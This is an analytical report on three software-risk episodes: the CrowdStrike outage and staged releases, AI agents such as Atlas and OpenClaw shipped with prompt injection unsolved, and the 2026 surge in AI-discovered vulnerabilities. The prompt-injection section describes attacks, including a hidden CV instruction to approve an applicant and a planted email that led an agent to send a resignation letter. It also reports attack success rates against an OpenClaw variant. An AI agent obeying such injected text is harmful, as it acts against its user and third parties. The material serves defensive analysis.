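ITPro reports an estimated cost of $5.4 billion. The estimate comes from Parametrix, which models technology outages for insurers, and covers direct losses at the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent of this, or about $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. It modelled the losses in the first week rather than adding up audited figures. The estimate excludes smaller companies, public bodies and all other countries, so the worldwide total was probably higher.

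Even insured companies may struggle to collect. United Airlines' cyber insurer has told a federal court that it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

The harm to hospitals is harder to measure. ASHE's *CrowdStrike posts preliminary post-incident report on recent global IT outage* says only that the effects on American hospitals varied. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later used internet scans to find hospital services that had stopped responding that day. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, including disruptions to services that staff use directly in patient care. The scans could not show whether any patient was harmed. They also could not establish that all the disrupted services ran Falcon, and CrowdStrike disputed the study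 for that reason.

Delta Air Lines suffered more than any other airline. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) gives Delta's own figures of about $500 million in losses and more than 7,000 cancelled flights. ITPro reports 5,000 cancellations and 40,000 servers that Delta had to reset by hand. The outage disrupted the plans of 1.3 million Delta customers, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

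### Who has paid

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled that the airline could try to prove gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Journalists disagreed about who had won. Reuters wrote that Delta could pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stressed that the judge had narrowed the fraud claim and that Delta had already dropped its product defect claim. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter to April 2026.

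Other large airlines with the same faulty file recovered much faster than Delta, so some of Delta's $500 million in losses may be due to the way it ran its own systems. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both say that Delta turned down their offers of help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. The US Transportation Department investigated Delta's treatment of passengers and closed the case without a penalty, but that does not settle who caused the losses.

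Passengers have had less success in court. A Texas judge dismissed their suit because federal airline deregulation law overrides their state-law claims, and an appeals court agreed in May 2026. *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit* (Curley, 2026) reports that one passenger has since asked the US Supreme Court to take the case.

CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued. Citing former employees, they alleged that the company had no quality assurance team for its updates and that executives put "speed over everything else". The same judge dismissed the suit in January 2026 because the shareholders had not shown intent to defraud, and the decision is now final. The ruling concerned what the company had told investors, so it does not show that the company's testing was adequate.

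CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies* puts the company's expenses from the outage, after insurance, at $60 million in the financial year to January 2025 and $118 million in the next. Another $18 million in the following quarter brought the total to $196 million, less than 4 per cent of Parametrix's estimate of other companies' losses. This excludes the special terms CrowdStrike gave customers to keep their business. The company's share price fell 32 per cent in the 11 days after the outage, erasing $25 billion of market value. But its revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was 26 per cent higher than a year earlier. This fits Anderson's argument that software makers pass on many of the losses their products cause.

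### The case for sending such files fast

CrowdStrike had a serious reason to release updates quickly. Attackers change their methods constantly, and a security product that recognises only last month's methods gives poor protection. CrowdStrike (2024) argued that regular updates let security products "quickly adapt to emerging threats". Because the company put detection rules in data files, it could respond to a new attack without rewriting, recertifying and reinstalling the sensor. Every hour of delay leaves customers open to an attack that the company already knows how to detect.

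This argument would be strong for a file that blocked an attack in progress, but the July file was meant to gather information about techniques that attackers might be using. Such information may reveal a real attack, but an hour's delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

Testing the file on a few ordinary Windows machines would have delayed the release by less time than CrowdStrike later took to withdraw it. Windows creates named pipes all the time, so the faulty rule would almost certainly have crashed a test machine within minutes.

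### How a staged release would have worked

A staged release limits the damage from faults that even a good test misses. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 0.1 per cent of the 8.5 million machines and waited to see what happened, the fault would have stopped only 8,500 computers. At 15 minutes per repair, technicians would have needed about 2,100 hours instead of 2.1 million.

The method works only if the fault appears before the second stage. The July fault would have been obvious, because nearly every machine in the first group would have stopped responding at once. A fault that crashes only one machine in a thousand would affect eight or nine of the 8,500, and the company might mistake these for ordinary breakdowns. It would then need to wait longer or use a larger second group. The first group also has to resemble the rest. If it contains only office laptops, it may not reveal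 a fault that affects hospital servers.

Waiting has a cost, because most customers go without the new protection in the meantime. A simple rule compares the two sides. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × N × C > w × r × L

where q is the chance that an update contains a fault that stops every machine, N is the number of machines the first stage would spare, C is the harm from one crash, w is the wait in hours, r is the number of intrusions per hour that the update would prevent on the waiting machines, and L is the harm from one intrusion.

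Suppose one update in 10,000 has such a fault. Waiting an hour then avoids about 850 crashes per update on average (8,491,500 ÷ 10,000). If an intrusion does as much harm as 100 crashes, the wait is worthwhile when the update would prevent fewer than about 8.5 intrusions an hour. For a four-hour wait, the limit falls to about two an hour. These inputs are invented, but a security company could estimate most of them from its own records. The calculation also treats 8.5 million simultaneous crashes as no worse than the same number spread over 10,000 updates. Simultaneous failures usually do more damage, so the calculation understates the value of waiting.

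Immediate release can be the better choice when an attack is spreading quickly. If 10,000 machines are infected and the number doubles every hour, an hour's delay allows another 10,000 infections, which is far worse than 850 expected crashes. In such an emergency, a company could reasonably shorten or skip the stages after a quick trial on its own machines. With a worm as fast as Slammer, the wait would hardly matter, because nobody could have written a new rule in time.

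### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

Within days, CrowdStrike corrected its build tools so that they compare the number of inputs defined with the number supplied, and it added the missing check to the sensor. It wrote tests that put a real pattern in every field and began testing every new rule before release, instead of only the first of each type. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

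The most important change is that CrowdStrike now releases new rules in stages, first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups. It waits after each stage and can reverse the update if problems appear. This would limit the damage from faults the company has not anticipated, whereas most of the other repairs deal with faults like the one in July. Customers can also choose when and where to install these updates. A hospital may sensibly ask to be among the last, but someone else still has to go first, and the hospital will go longer without the newest protection.

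From April 2025, Microsoft also required other security companies in its partner programme for antivirus makers to release updates gradually and monitor the results. Later that year it added quick machine recovery to Windows 11, which lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start connect to the internet from recovery mode and download a repair. This might have spared technicians from visiting many of the machines that failed in 2024, though it works only if the computer can get online and Microsoft has a repair ready.

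In July 2025, Microsoft also gave security companies a private preview of tools for running their products outside the kernel. The bug had crashed Windows because CrowdStrike's software ran in the kernel, while a similar mistake outside it would crash only the product. The move will take time, and CrowdStrike wrote after the outage that Windows still needed significant work before a strong security product could do without a kernel driver.

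These changes apply to security products on Windows, but other companies also send out configuration files quickly. In November 2025 Cloudflare, which manages web traffic for many other sites, changed a file that its bot-detection system uses. Computer Weekly reports that the file grew larger than expected, spread across the company's network and caused crashes that disrupted the web for millions of people. As at CrowdStrike, a small change to a data file stopped the software that read it. Every company should have learned from the CrowdStrike outage, 16 months earlier, to release such files in stages.

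## AI agents released with a known, unsolved weakness

Some makers of AI agents have released products with a serious weakness that they knew about and could not patch, whereas CrowdStrike sent out its faulty file without knowing about the bug and withdrew it 78 minutes later. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal by using software tools, for example to read mail or run code. The weakness is prompt injection, in which text hidden in material an AI system reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. OpenAI admitted the weakness the day after it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. The developers of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread in early 2026, admit it in their documentation.

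### Why no patch removes prompt injection

A recruiter might use software that has a language model score each CV against a job description. A candidate could add a line, hidden from the recruiter, that instructs the model to approve the application. If the model follows that instruction, it has treated part of the CV as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives this example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an assessment the NCSC published in December 2025.

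Older software can confuse data with instructions too. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so it never runs the text as a command.

Engineers cannot fully separate instructions from data in a language model. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can label the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, which makes an attack less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. Filters that block known phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. David C concluded that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection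 as thoroughly as SQL injection.

Training a model to resist one prompt injection attack does not remove the weakness, as a patch can for an ordinary bug. If a lock accepts expired codes because it never checks the date, a patch can make it refuse all of them. Training lowers the chance that one kind of attack will succeed, but nobody can list the attacks that still work. The security lag for prompt injection therefore has no known end, whereas the lag for an ordinary bug ends when users install the patch.

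Engineers can still limit the harm an attack does. David C recommended restricting the agent's actions with ordinary code, which doesn't depend on the model's judgement. He endorsed a rule from an online discussion that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. An agent reading a stranger's email could then summarise it but not forward the user's files. He wrote that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

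He also feared that the history of SQL injection would repeat itself. Researchers described that weakness in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to produce safer defaults. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, but unlike SQL injection, the weakness in these models has no complete fix.

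### The release of Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, to all Mac users on 21 October 2025. Its agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types for the user, was available only as a preview for paying customers. The agent could not run code, download files or open other programs. It was supposed to pause on sensitive sites, such as banks, unless the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out of their accounts. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI warned that these safeguards "will not stop every attack" and told users to weigh the tradeoffs.

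The next day OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He expected attackers to spend a lot of time and money exploiting it. His long-term goal was an agent that people could trust as they would their most security-aware colleague.

The programmer Simon Willison answered Stuckey point by point in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). He praised the logged-out mode and OpenAI's plan to look for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly, which should leave each attack only a short time to work. But he thought it unfair to make users decide when it was safe to log in. He would lend a friend his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, whereas an AI system would not. OpenAI had also advertised that the agent would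 pause when the user switched to another program, but it kept working when Willison tried this on GitHub and an online banking site, though two sites are a small test.

Outside researchers had found similar weaknesses in AI browsers from companies other than OpenAI. Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that users had posted examples of successful attacks on Atlas within two days of its launch. The MIT computer scientist Srini Devadas told Nolan that an assistant needs access to people's data and privileges to be useful, so an attacker who tricks the assistant has in effect tricked its owner.

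By December OpenAI had changed its account of the problem. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams that target people. The company had trained a language model to attack its own agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. The model could test each attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

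OpenAI said the updated agent spotted the planted email and warned the user. However, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. Stopping one known attack is encouraging, but it does not show how the agent would handle new ones.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August and that ChatGPT would take over its functions. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives no security reason for the change. The replacement supports account logins and file downloads, although OpenAI had blocked Atlas's agent from downloading files at launch. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's James Sun credited the new features to lessons from Atlas users who "took a leap of faith on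 a new browser".

### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate for prompt injection means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table shows the results for other rates.

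| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A maker who wants to keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts below 1 per cent needs to hold the attacker's success rate to about one in 100,000 per attempt. By the 3/n rule, the maker would need about 300,000 trials in which every attack failed to demonstrate this. Willison made the same point when he wrote that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

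Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats the same message may fail every time for the same reason, in which case the formula overestimates the danger. But an attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the formula predicts. Attackers can also spread their attempts across many people's agents. If a message works on 1 per cent of agents and reaches a million of them, about 10,000 will obey it, even though each owner received it only once.

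*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports an independent test of a working agent, QClaw, which is a variant of OpenClaw. Of the 205 attacks tried, 113 (55.1 per cent) succeeded. The attacks fell into 13 categories and went well beyond prompt injection. Those that sought passwords and other credentials succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time, and those that tried to send data out succeeded 80 per cent.

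The 55.1 per cent is the share of different attacks that succeeded, so it cannot be used in the formula as the chance of success per attempt. Some of the attacks might work every time and others never. The figure shows that QClaw was poorly protected against attackers who tried a range of methods, but the owner cannot use it to estimate how likely a break-in is over a year of use. Neither the launch post nor the December statement gives a success rate for Atlas.

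### How OpenClaw spread

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as an experiment on his own Mac. It connects a language model to messaging apps, files, a web browser and the command line, so its owner can ask for something in a chat and have the agent do it. Its earlier names were Clawdbot and Moltbot, and it became OpenClaw in late January 2026.

Steinberger saved the first piece of code on 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub (Willison, 2026). A star is a public bookmark, so the star count measures interest better than use.

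OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but some owners made it reachable from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found that the number of exposed installations rose in under a week from about 1,000 to 21,639 on 31 January. Most still required an access token, a kind of password, so a visitor could find them but not necessarily use them.

Later counts were higher. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed installations at 28,663 internet addresses and judged 63 per cent of the deployments it observed vulnerable. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported on 12 February that SecurityScorecard's count had passed 135,000. Censys confirmed only 63,070 on 31 March, according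 to longform.social. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations, including more than 15,000 that attackers could take over directly.

These figures are too inconsistent to establish a trend, because each depends on how the researchers searched and what they counted as one installation. The difference between exposed and exploitable installations matters more. The totals in *ASTELD* imply that about 3 per cent of exposed installations were open to direct takeover, far below SecurityScorecard's 63 per cent, which probably reflects a looser definition of "vulnerable". Even so, 15,000 installations is a large number for software that can read its owner's mail and run commands.

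### Hundreds of ordinary bugs

OpenClaw had other problems besides prompt injection. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories (notices describing a vulnerability) from 31 January to 15 April 2026 by the part of the software they concerned, as the table shows.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
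| Links to messaging services | 119 | 25.3% |
| Checks on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Link between the model's decisions and its tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox, an isolated area for risky actions | 39 | 8.3% |
| Add-ons | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 6 | 1.3% |

Most of these were conventional mistakes that a patch could fix. Many of the messaging flaws, for example, arose because the software identified people by details they could change. The researchers thought the deeper problem was that OpenClaw handled trust separately in each of its parts. An attacker could combine several moderate flaws in different parts to take over completely, and repairing one part did not fix the overall design.

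Only 11 advisories concerned the text the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. OpenClaw tells researchers in its documentation that it usually closes reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a permission check or the sandbox. The advisories mostly record flaws that the developers could patch, so the low count is poor evidence of how serious prompt injection was, since they had no way to fix it.

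The developers published new advisories more slowly over time. The 470 advisories in the first 75 days averaged about six a day. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 up to 15 May, which implies about four a day over the last month of that period. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) reports that OpenClaw accounted for 629 of the 10,492 advisories from 2026 that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September, more than any other project. That reflects its popularity with researchers as well as the quality of its code.

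### How OpenClaw's developers responded

Security was not an early priority for OpenClaw. *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous*, by the security vendor Aikido, reports that Steinberger told a researcher who raised a problem that it "isn't really something that he wants to prioritize". Jamieson O'Reilly, who demonstrated some of the agent's early security problems, uploaded a malicious add-on to its marketplace to prove a point, and the add-on became the most popular one there. He later joined the project as its lead security adviser.

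Steinberger later wrote in a post for OpenClaw that the project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. The developers published 535 as advisories and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. He complained that many merely stated that an agent which runs commands can run commands. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, examined 358 public issues labelled as security-related and kept 180 as concrete security reports. Of those, 43 were still open.

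The developers fixed faulty permission checks and sandbox escapes, moved functions out of the core program and began testing every proposed change automatically. Nvidia, Microsoft, Tencent and OpenAI, where Steinberger now leads a team, contributed staff, money or tools. Some repairs removed features that ordinary users liked.

The documentation advises owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model through prompt injection, and to limit what the model can reach. It suggests having a second agent, with no tools, read untrusted material and pass on a summary. But in the May 2026 version, by default, the sandbox is off and the agent can run commands on its owner's computer without asking. The developers say they chose the second default deliberately, for a personal assistant with one trusted owner.

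In February, 20 researchers published *Agents of Chaos*, a study of two weeks of attacks on six OpenClaw agents. Steinberger objected that the researchers had disabled safeguards and given the agents broad access without a sandbox, then presented the results as what users get. He has a point about the disabled safeguards. But by the developers' own description, an owner who accepts the defaults also gets broad access and no sandbox.

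### The makers' defence

Makers first point to layers of protection, each meant to catch attacks that the others miss. But the layers may share a weakness, as Knight and Leveson found with separately written programs. If a second language model checks the first, wording that works against one may also work against the other. A maker who relies on layers should publish how often attackers who can adapt to the defences succeed against the whole product, and how many attempts they were allowed.

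Developers also argue that they learn from use. When one customer is attacked, OpenAI can train the agent to resist that attack for everyone. Its best published example, the December update, is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because OpenAI's own automated attacker found the attacks that prompted the update. OpenAI wrote that this attacker had discovered strategies absent from outside reports, so at least some of the learning did not require public users. To show that release itself improves security, OpenAI would need to report what it learned only from customers, how quickly it responded, and how many people were harmed in the meantime.

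One defence of these releases is that adults may accept a risk that the maker has disclosed. This argument is strongest for a programmer who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer and has read the documentation. George Chalhoub of University College London doubted that it applies to most users of AI browsers. He told Nolan that people import their passwords and browsing history without realising what they are sharing, so "they're not really opting in knowingly". Makers could test whether new users understand the risk by asking them what their agent can access and what a hostile web page could make it do.

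### The critics' answer

Critics reply that the user is not the only person at risk. An agent that leaks its user's inbox also exposes the people who wrote to that user, even if they never installed anything. In the recruitment example, the victims are the honest candidates. Some users did not choose to install the agent either. Willison reported that an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of the coding tool Cline that also installed OpenClaw. The attacker did nothing worse, but a warning in OpenClaw's documentation could not help people who didn't know OpenClaw was installed.

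The comparison with scams is also limited because agents built on the same model are likely to react alike, while people may react differently to the same fraudulent email. An attacker who finds wording that works can therefore use it on many people before the maker responds. Stuckey compared the problem to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and wanted everyone to learn responsible use. Willison answered that the average user never learned to avoid viruses, and that efforts to stop them have been more successful on phones, where the system tightly restricts what software can do.

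The critics' counts of advisories and exposed installations do not show how many people lost money or data. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but that does not establish that OpenClaw caused the breaches. Critics who want a longer delay would need to document such losses and show that they exceed what the agents' users gain.

They also need to say what release should wait for. If prompt injection will never be fully solved, waiting for a solution amounts to a permanent ban. A more practical demand is that makers grant an agent each kind of access only once protection for it is in place. A maker could first release an agent that reads public web pages while logged out, then let it draft emails that the user must send. The maker would let it send messages or move money only after showing that ordinary code, outside the model, limits what a successful attack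 can do. This would work like a staged release that expands the agent's powers instead of the number of users, and users would lose some convenience at every stage.

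## Software flaws found by AI faster than they could be repaired in 2026

Engineers can patch most software flaws, unlike prompt injection. But in 2026 AI systems began to find flaws faster than people could write, test and install patches. Some of these flaws had been in widely used programs for more than a decade. Software makers had released that code expecting to repair flaws as they emerged, but a great many emerged within a few months.

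### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic introduced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Oracle's Gambit* that it was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. A model that can break into software can also help the software's developers find vulnerabilities, so Anthropic held back the public release and gave selected partners early access to look for them, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

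The best-known result comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers already tested Firefox by fuzzing, or feeding it malformed input. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), they built a system on top of their fuzzing setup that used Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to examine old code in the browser's engine. They found and fixed 271 bugs for a single release, Firefox 150. Landolt and colleagues put this at about ten times the number found with Opus 4.6.

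Other companies' patch counts rose just as steeply. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. One update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, up from 11 in an equivalent update the year before. Google staff had reported 401 of the 433.

The repairs took a lot of labour. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs that Mythos found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Mozilla had an easier task because it controls Firefox's code and can send a new version straight to its users. A bank, by contrast, runs software from hundreds of suppliers and has to check that each patch does not break something else.

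### What 100,000 entries measure

The most quoted measure of the surge in software flaws is the number of CVEs, or catalogued vulnerabilities. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecast about 59,000 for the year, with an upper bound near 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November.

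*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares VulnCheck's count with that of another tracker, CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 CVEs the next morning and 48,150 for all of 2025. By either count, the 2026 total was already more than double the 2025 total with seven weeks of the year left. At the average rate in VulnCheck's count, the year would end with about 115,000.

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI accounts for most of the increase. But by 9 November, VulnCheck had credited only 442 of the year's CVEs to Anthropic, less than 0.5 per cent. Most came from the many other researchers and companies that now search code with AI tools, so withholding one model would not have stopped the increase.

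The count also rises for reasons unrelated to new dangers. GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old flaws that nobody had catalogued. Many open-source projects are also only now receiving sustained scrutiny, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). Linux kernel developers, who published the third-largest number of CVEs in 2025, give entries to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, because "any bug could be a security bug", as Jericho (2026) explains in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*. However, the catalogue leaves out even dangerous flaws in the small, short-lived programs that AI assistants write for individual users.

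The average new entry is also less serious than before. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) found that the share of critical vulnerabilities had roughly halved as the total grew. If the total doubles while the critical share halves, the number of critical flaws stays about the same.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers use only about 1.4 per cent of catalogued flaws and says the share has been stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). A stable share still means more exploited flaws as the catalogue grows, so it does not imply that the burden of urgent patching stays flat, as Help Net Security concludes. At 1.4 per cent, 48,150 entries would include about 670 exploited flaws and 100,222 would include about 1,400. VulnCheck added 1,363 to its list of exploited flaws in 2026.

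A separate list of flaws known to have been exploited, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, showed no increase in July. By 27 November it had grown by 324 entries, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). This 45 per cent increase is much smaller than the increase in CVEs but too large to dismiss. Some of it may reflect closer monitoring by defenders.

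Attackers have also become quicker. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Another company, Recorded Future, reports an average that fell from 72 hours to 24. The two companies cannot be measuring the same thing, but both found a large drop.

### The PHP flaws of October

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. Among websites whose server language outsiders can identify, about 70 per cent use it, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers had to repair two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a server.

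Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but none had made one work. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, reports that two groups succeeded with the help of AI. The security firm Calif used OpenAI's models through the company's Patch the Planet programme, and Google's security company Wiz used in-house models. Both reported their findings to the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP language. If two teams could find the same flaws independently, criminals with similar tools might find them too, so the foundation could not safely keep them secret for long.

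On 20 October it announced that an emergency update was coming. It gave 18 hours' notice, according to an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, so that website owners could prepare. Many could not have reacted quickly to a patch released without warning in the middle of the night.

The plan failed within hours. More than 12 hours before the patch was due, somebody accidentally released a video demonstrating the vulnerability, and others used AI to work out the details from it. A security company then published its own version of the fix six hours early, which gave attackers another way to learn what was wrong with unpatched servers. OpenAI also announced the discovery that day, and Sundararajan thinks this drew attention far beyond the security profession.

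Governments told owners to take affected sites offline until they could patch them, and several European government websites went offline. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave similar advice. Owners who followed it accepted a certain but limited loss to avoid a possible intrusion, which was reasonable once a working attack was circulating.

The official patch arrived on 21 October. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands before the leak to millions, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince. The rise shows how quickly attackers began trying to exploit the flaw. It does not measure how many servers they took over, because attempts can fail and one attacker can make many of them.

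The patch did not cover older versions of PHP, which many sites still ran. Volunteers, including the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý, helped supply updates for those versions. Owners of those sites therefore had to find, trust and install an unofficial patch while attackers were already scanning for unpatched servers.

Giving advance notice was defensible, because releasing the patch without warning would not have kept the flaws secret either. Attackers can find them by comparing the old code with the new, and AI speeds up the comparison. But the foundation and its helpers could have prepared patches for the most popular old versions before the announcement. That would have taken longer, and someone else might have found the flaws in the meantime, so the best delay depends on how soon others are likely to find them.

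Defenders had to deal with more than PHP that week. GitLab, which makes a tool for software developers, repaired a flaw that affected 12 years of releases, and Oracle repaired a serious one in Java. Some security specialists called the month "Black October".

### How a backlog grows

Suppose 400 flaws a week arrive at a company that can repair 300. The number waiting grows by the difference:

backlog after t weeks = (400 − 300) × t

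After ten weeks, 1,000 flaws are waiting. If the company repairs them in order of arrival, a new one waits about 3.3 weeks (1,000 ÷ 300). After a year, 5,200 are waiting and a new flaw waits more than 17 weeks, even though the company still repairs 300 a week.

The order of repair makes a large difference. If attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of flaws, only about six of each week's 400 are urgent. A company that could identify those six would repair them at once and let the rest wait. Nobody can identify them perfectly, but CISA moved towards this approach in June, when it dropped fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already exploit and those on machines exposed to the internet.

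This simple calculation assumes that 400 flaws will arrive every week forever. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, replaces that with a model of where the flaws come from. A program contains a stock of hidden flaws. Programmers add to it when they change the code, and discovery reduces it. In simplified form,

weekly change in hidden flaws = new flaws − discoveries − flaws removed unnoticed

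weekly discoveries = k × λ × hidden flaws

weekly change in backlog = discoveries worth acting on − repairs.

Here λ is the share of hidden flaws that people would find each week without AI, and k is how many times faster AI makes the search. "Flaws removed unnoticed" includes, for example, vulnerabilities that happened to be in old code that was deleted. The backlog stays bounded only if, over the long run, people can repair the flaws worth acting on faster than they arrive.

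For example, suppose a program has 40,000 hidden flaws, people find 0.5 per cent of them each week, and programmers add 200 new ones. People then find 200 flaws a week, so the number of hidden flaws stays steady. If AI doubles the speed of the search, discoveries jump to 400 a week. They fall back towards 200 as the number of hidden flaws shrinks, because in the long run people cannot find more flaws than programmers add. An even faster search would reduce the number of hidden flaws sooner, but discoveries would still settle at 200 a week.

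If every discovered flaw needs a repair and the company can repair 300 a week, the backlog peaks and then disappears. If programmers also write 77 per cent more code, the increase that Agarwal and colleagues measured in projects that adopted coding agents, and the density of flaws stays the same, they add 354 flaws a week. That is more than the company can repair, so the backlog never clears.

| Weeks after AI doubles the search | Flaws waiting if programmers add 200 a week | Flaws waiting if they add 354 a week |
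|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 980 |
| 69 | 3,070 | 6,020 |
| 160 | 0 | 12,300 |

After ten weeks, the two cases look almost the same, so a company whose backlog grows in the first months of AI-assisted search cannot tell from the backlog alone whether the growth is temporary.

Faghani adds two effects that make a backlog more dangerous than its size suggests. Overloaded staff prioritize flaws less well, so serious ones may wait behind trivial ones. Attackers using AI also write exploits faster. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, users are exposed for ten days. If AI lets attackers write the exploit four times as fast, in five days, users are exposed for 25.

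The last part of the model describes how an intrusion spreads between computers. The intrusion dies out if each compromised system infects, on average, fewer than one other before someone contains it. Unrepaired flaws make it easier for the intrusion to spread. Companies can limit the spread through segmentation, which means restricting the connections between systems.

Faghani simulated 260 connected systems with AI finding flaws eight times faster, in a network where a few hubs had most of the connections. Doubling repair capacity lowered the damage score to 0.657, while segmentation that cut the strength of connections by 60 per cent left it at 0.828. Doing both gave 0.623. Faster repair did much better than segmentation in these results, although the paper's summary suggests segmentation can work better in networks of this kind. The simulation's inputs are invented, so neither ranking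 is evidence of what a real company should buy first. The condition that repairs must outpace arrivals is better supported, because it follows from simple accounting.

### Giving defenders a head start

Glasswing approached the same problem differently, by giving defenders a better tool before attackers had it. Landolt and colleagues modelled that decision as a game in which an AI laboratory first chooses how many weeks to withhold a new model from attackers. A defender then races to patch vulnerabilities before an attacker exploits them.

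The attacker must only find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender must find the flaw and then write, test and release a patch. Users then take about nine more weeks to install the patch. Each week, each player attempts one step, which succeeds with a probability p that depends on the AI model in use, so a step takes 1/p weeks on average.

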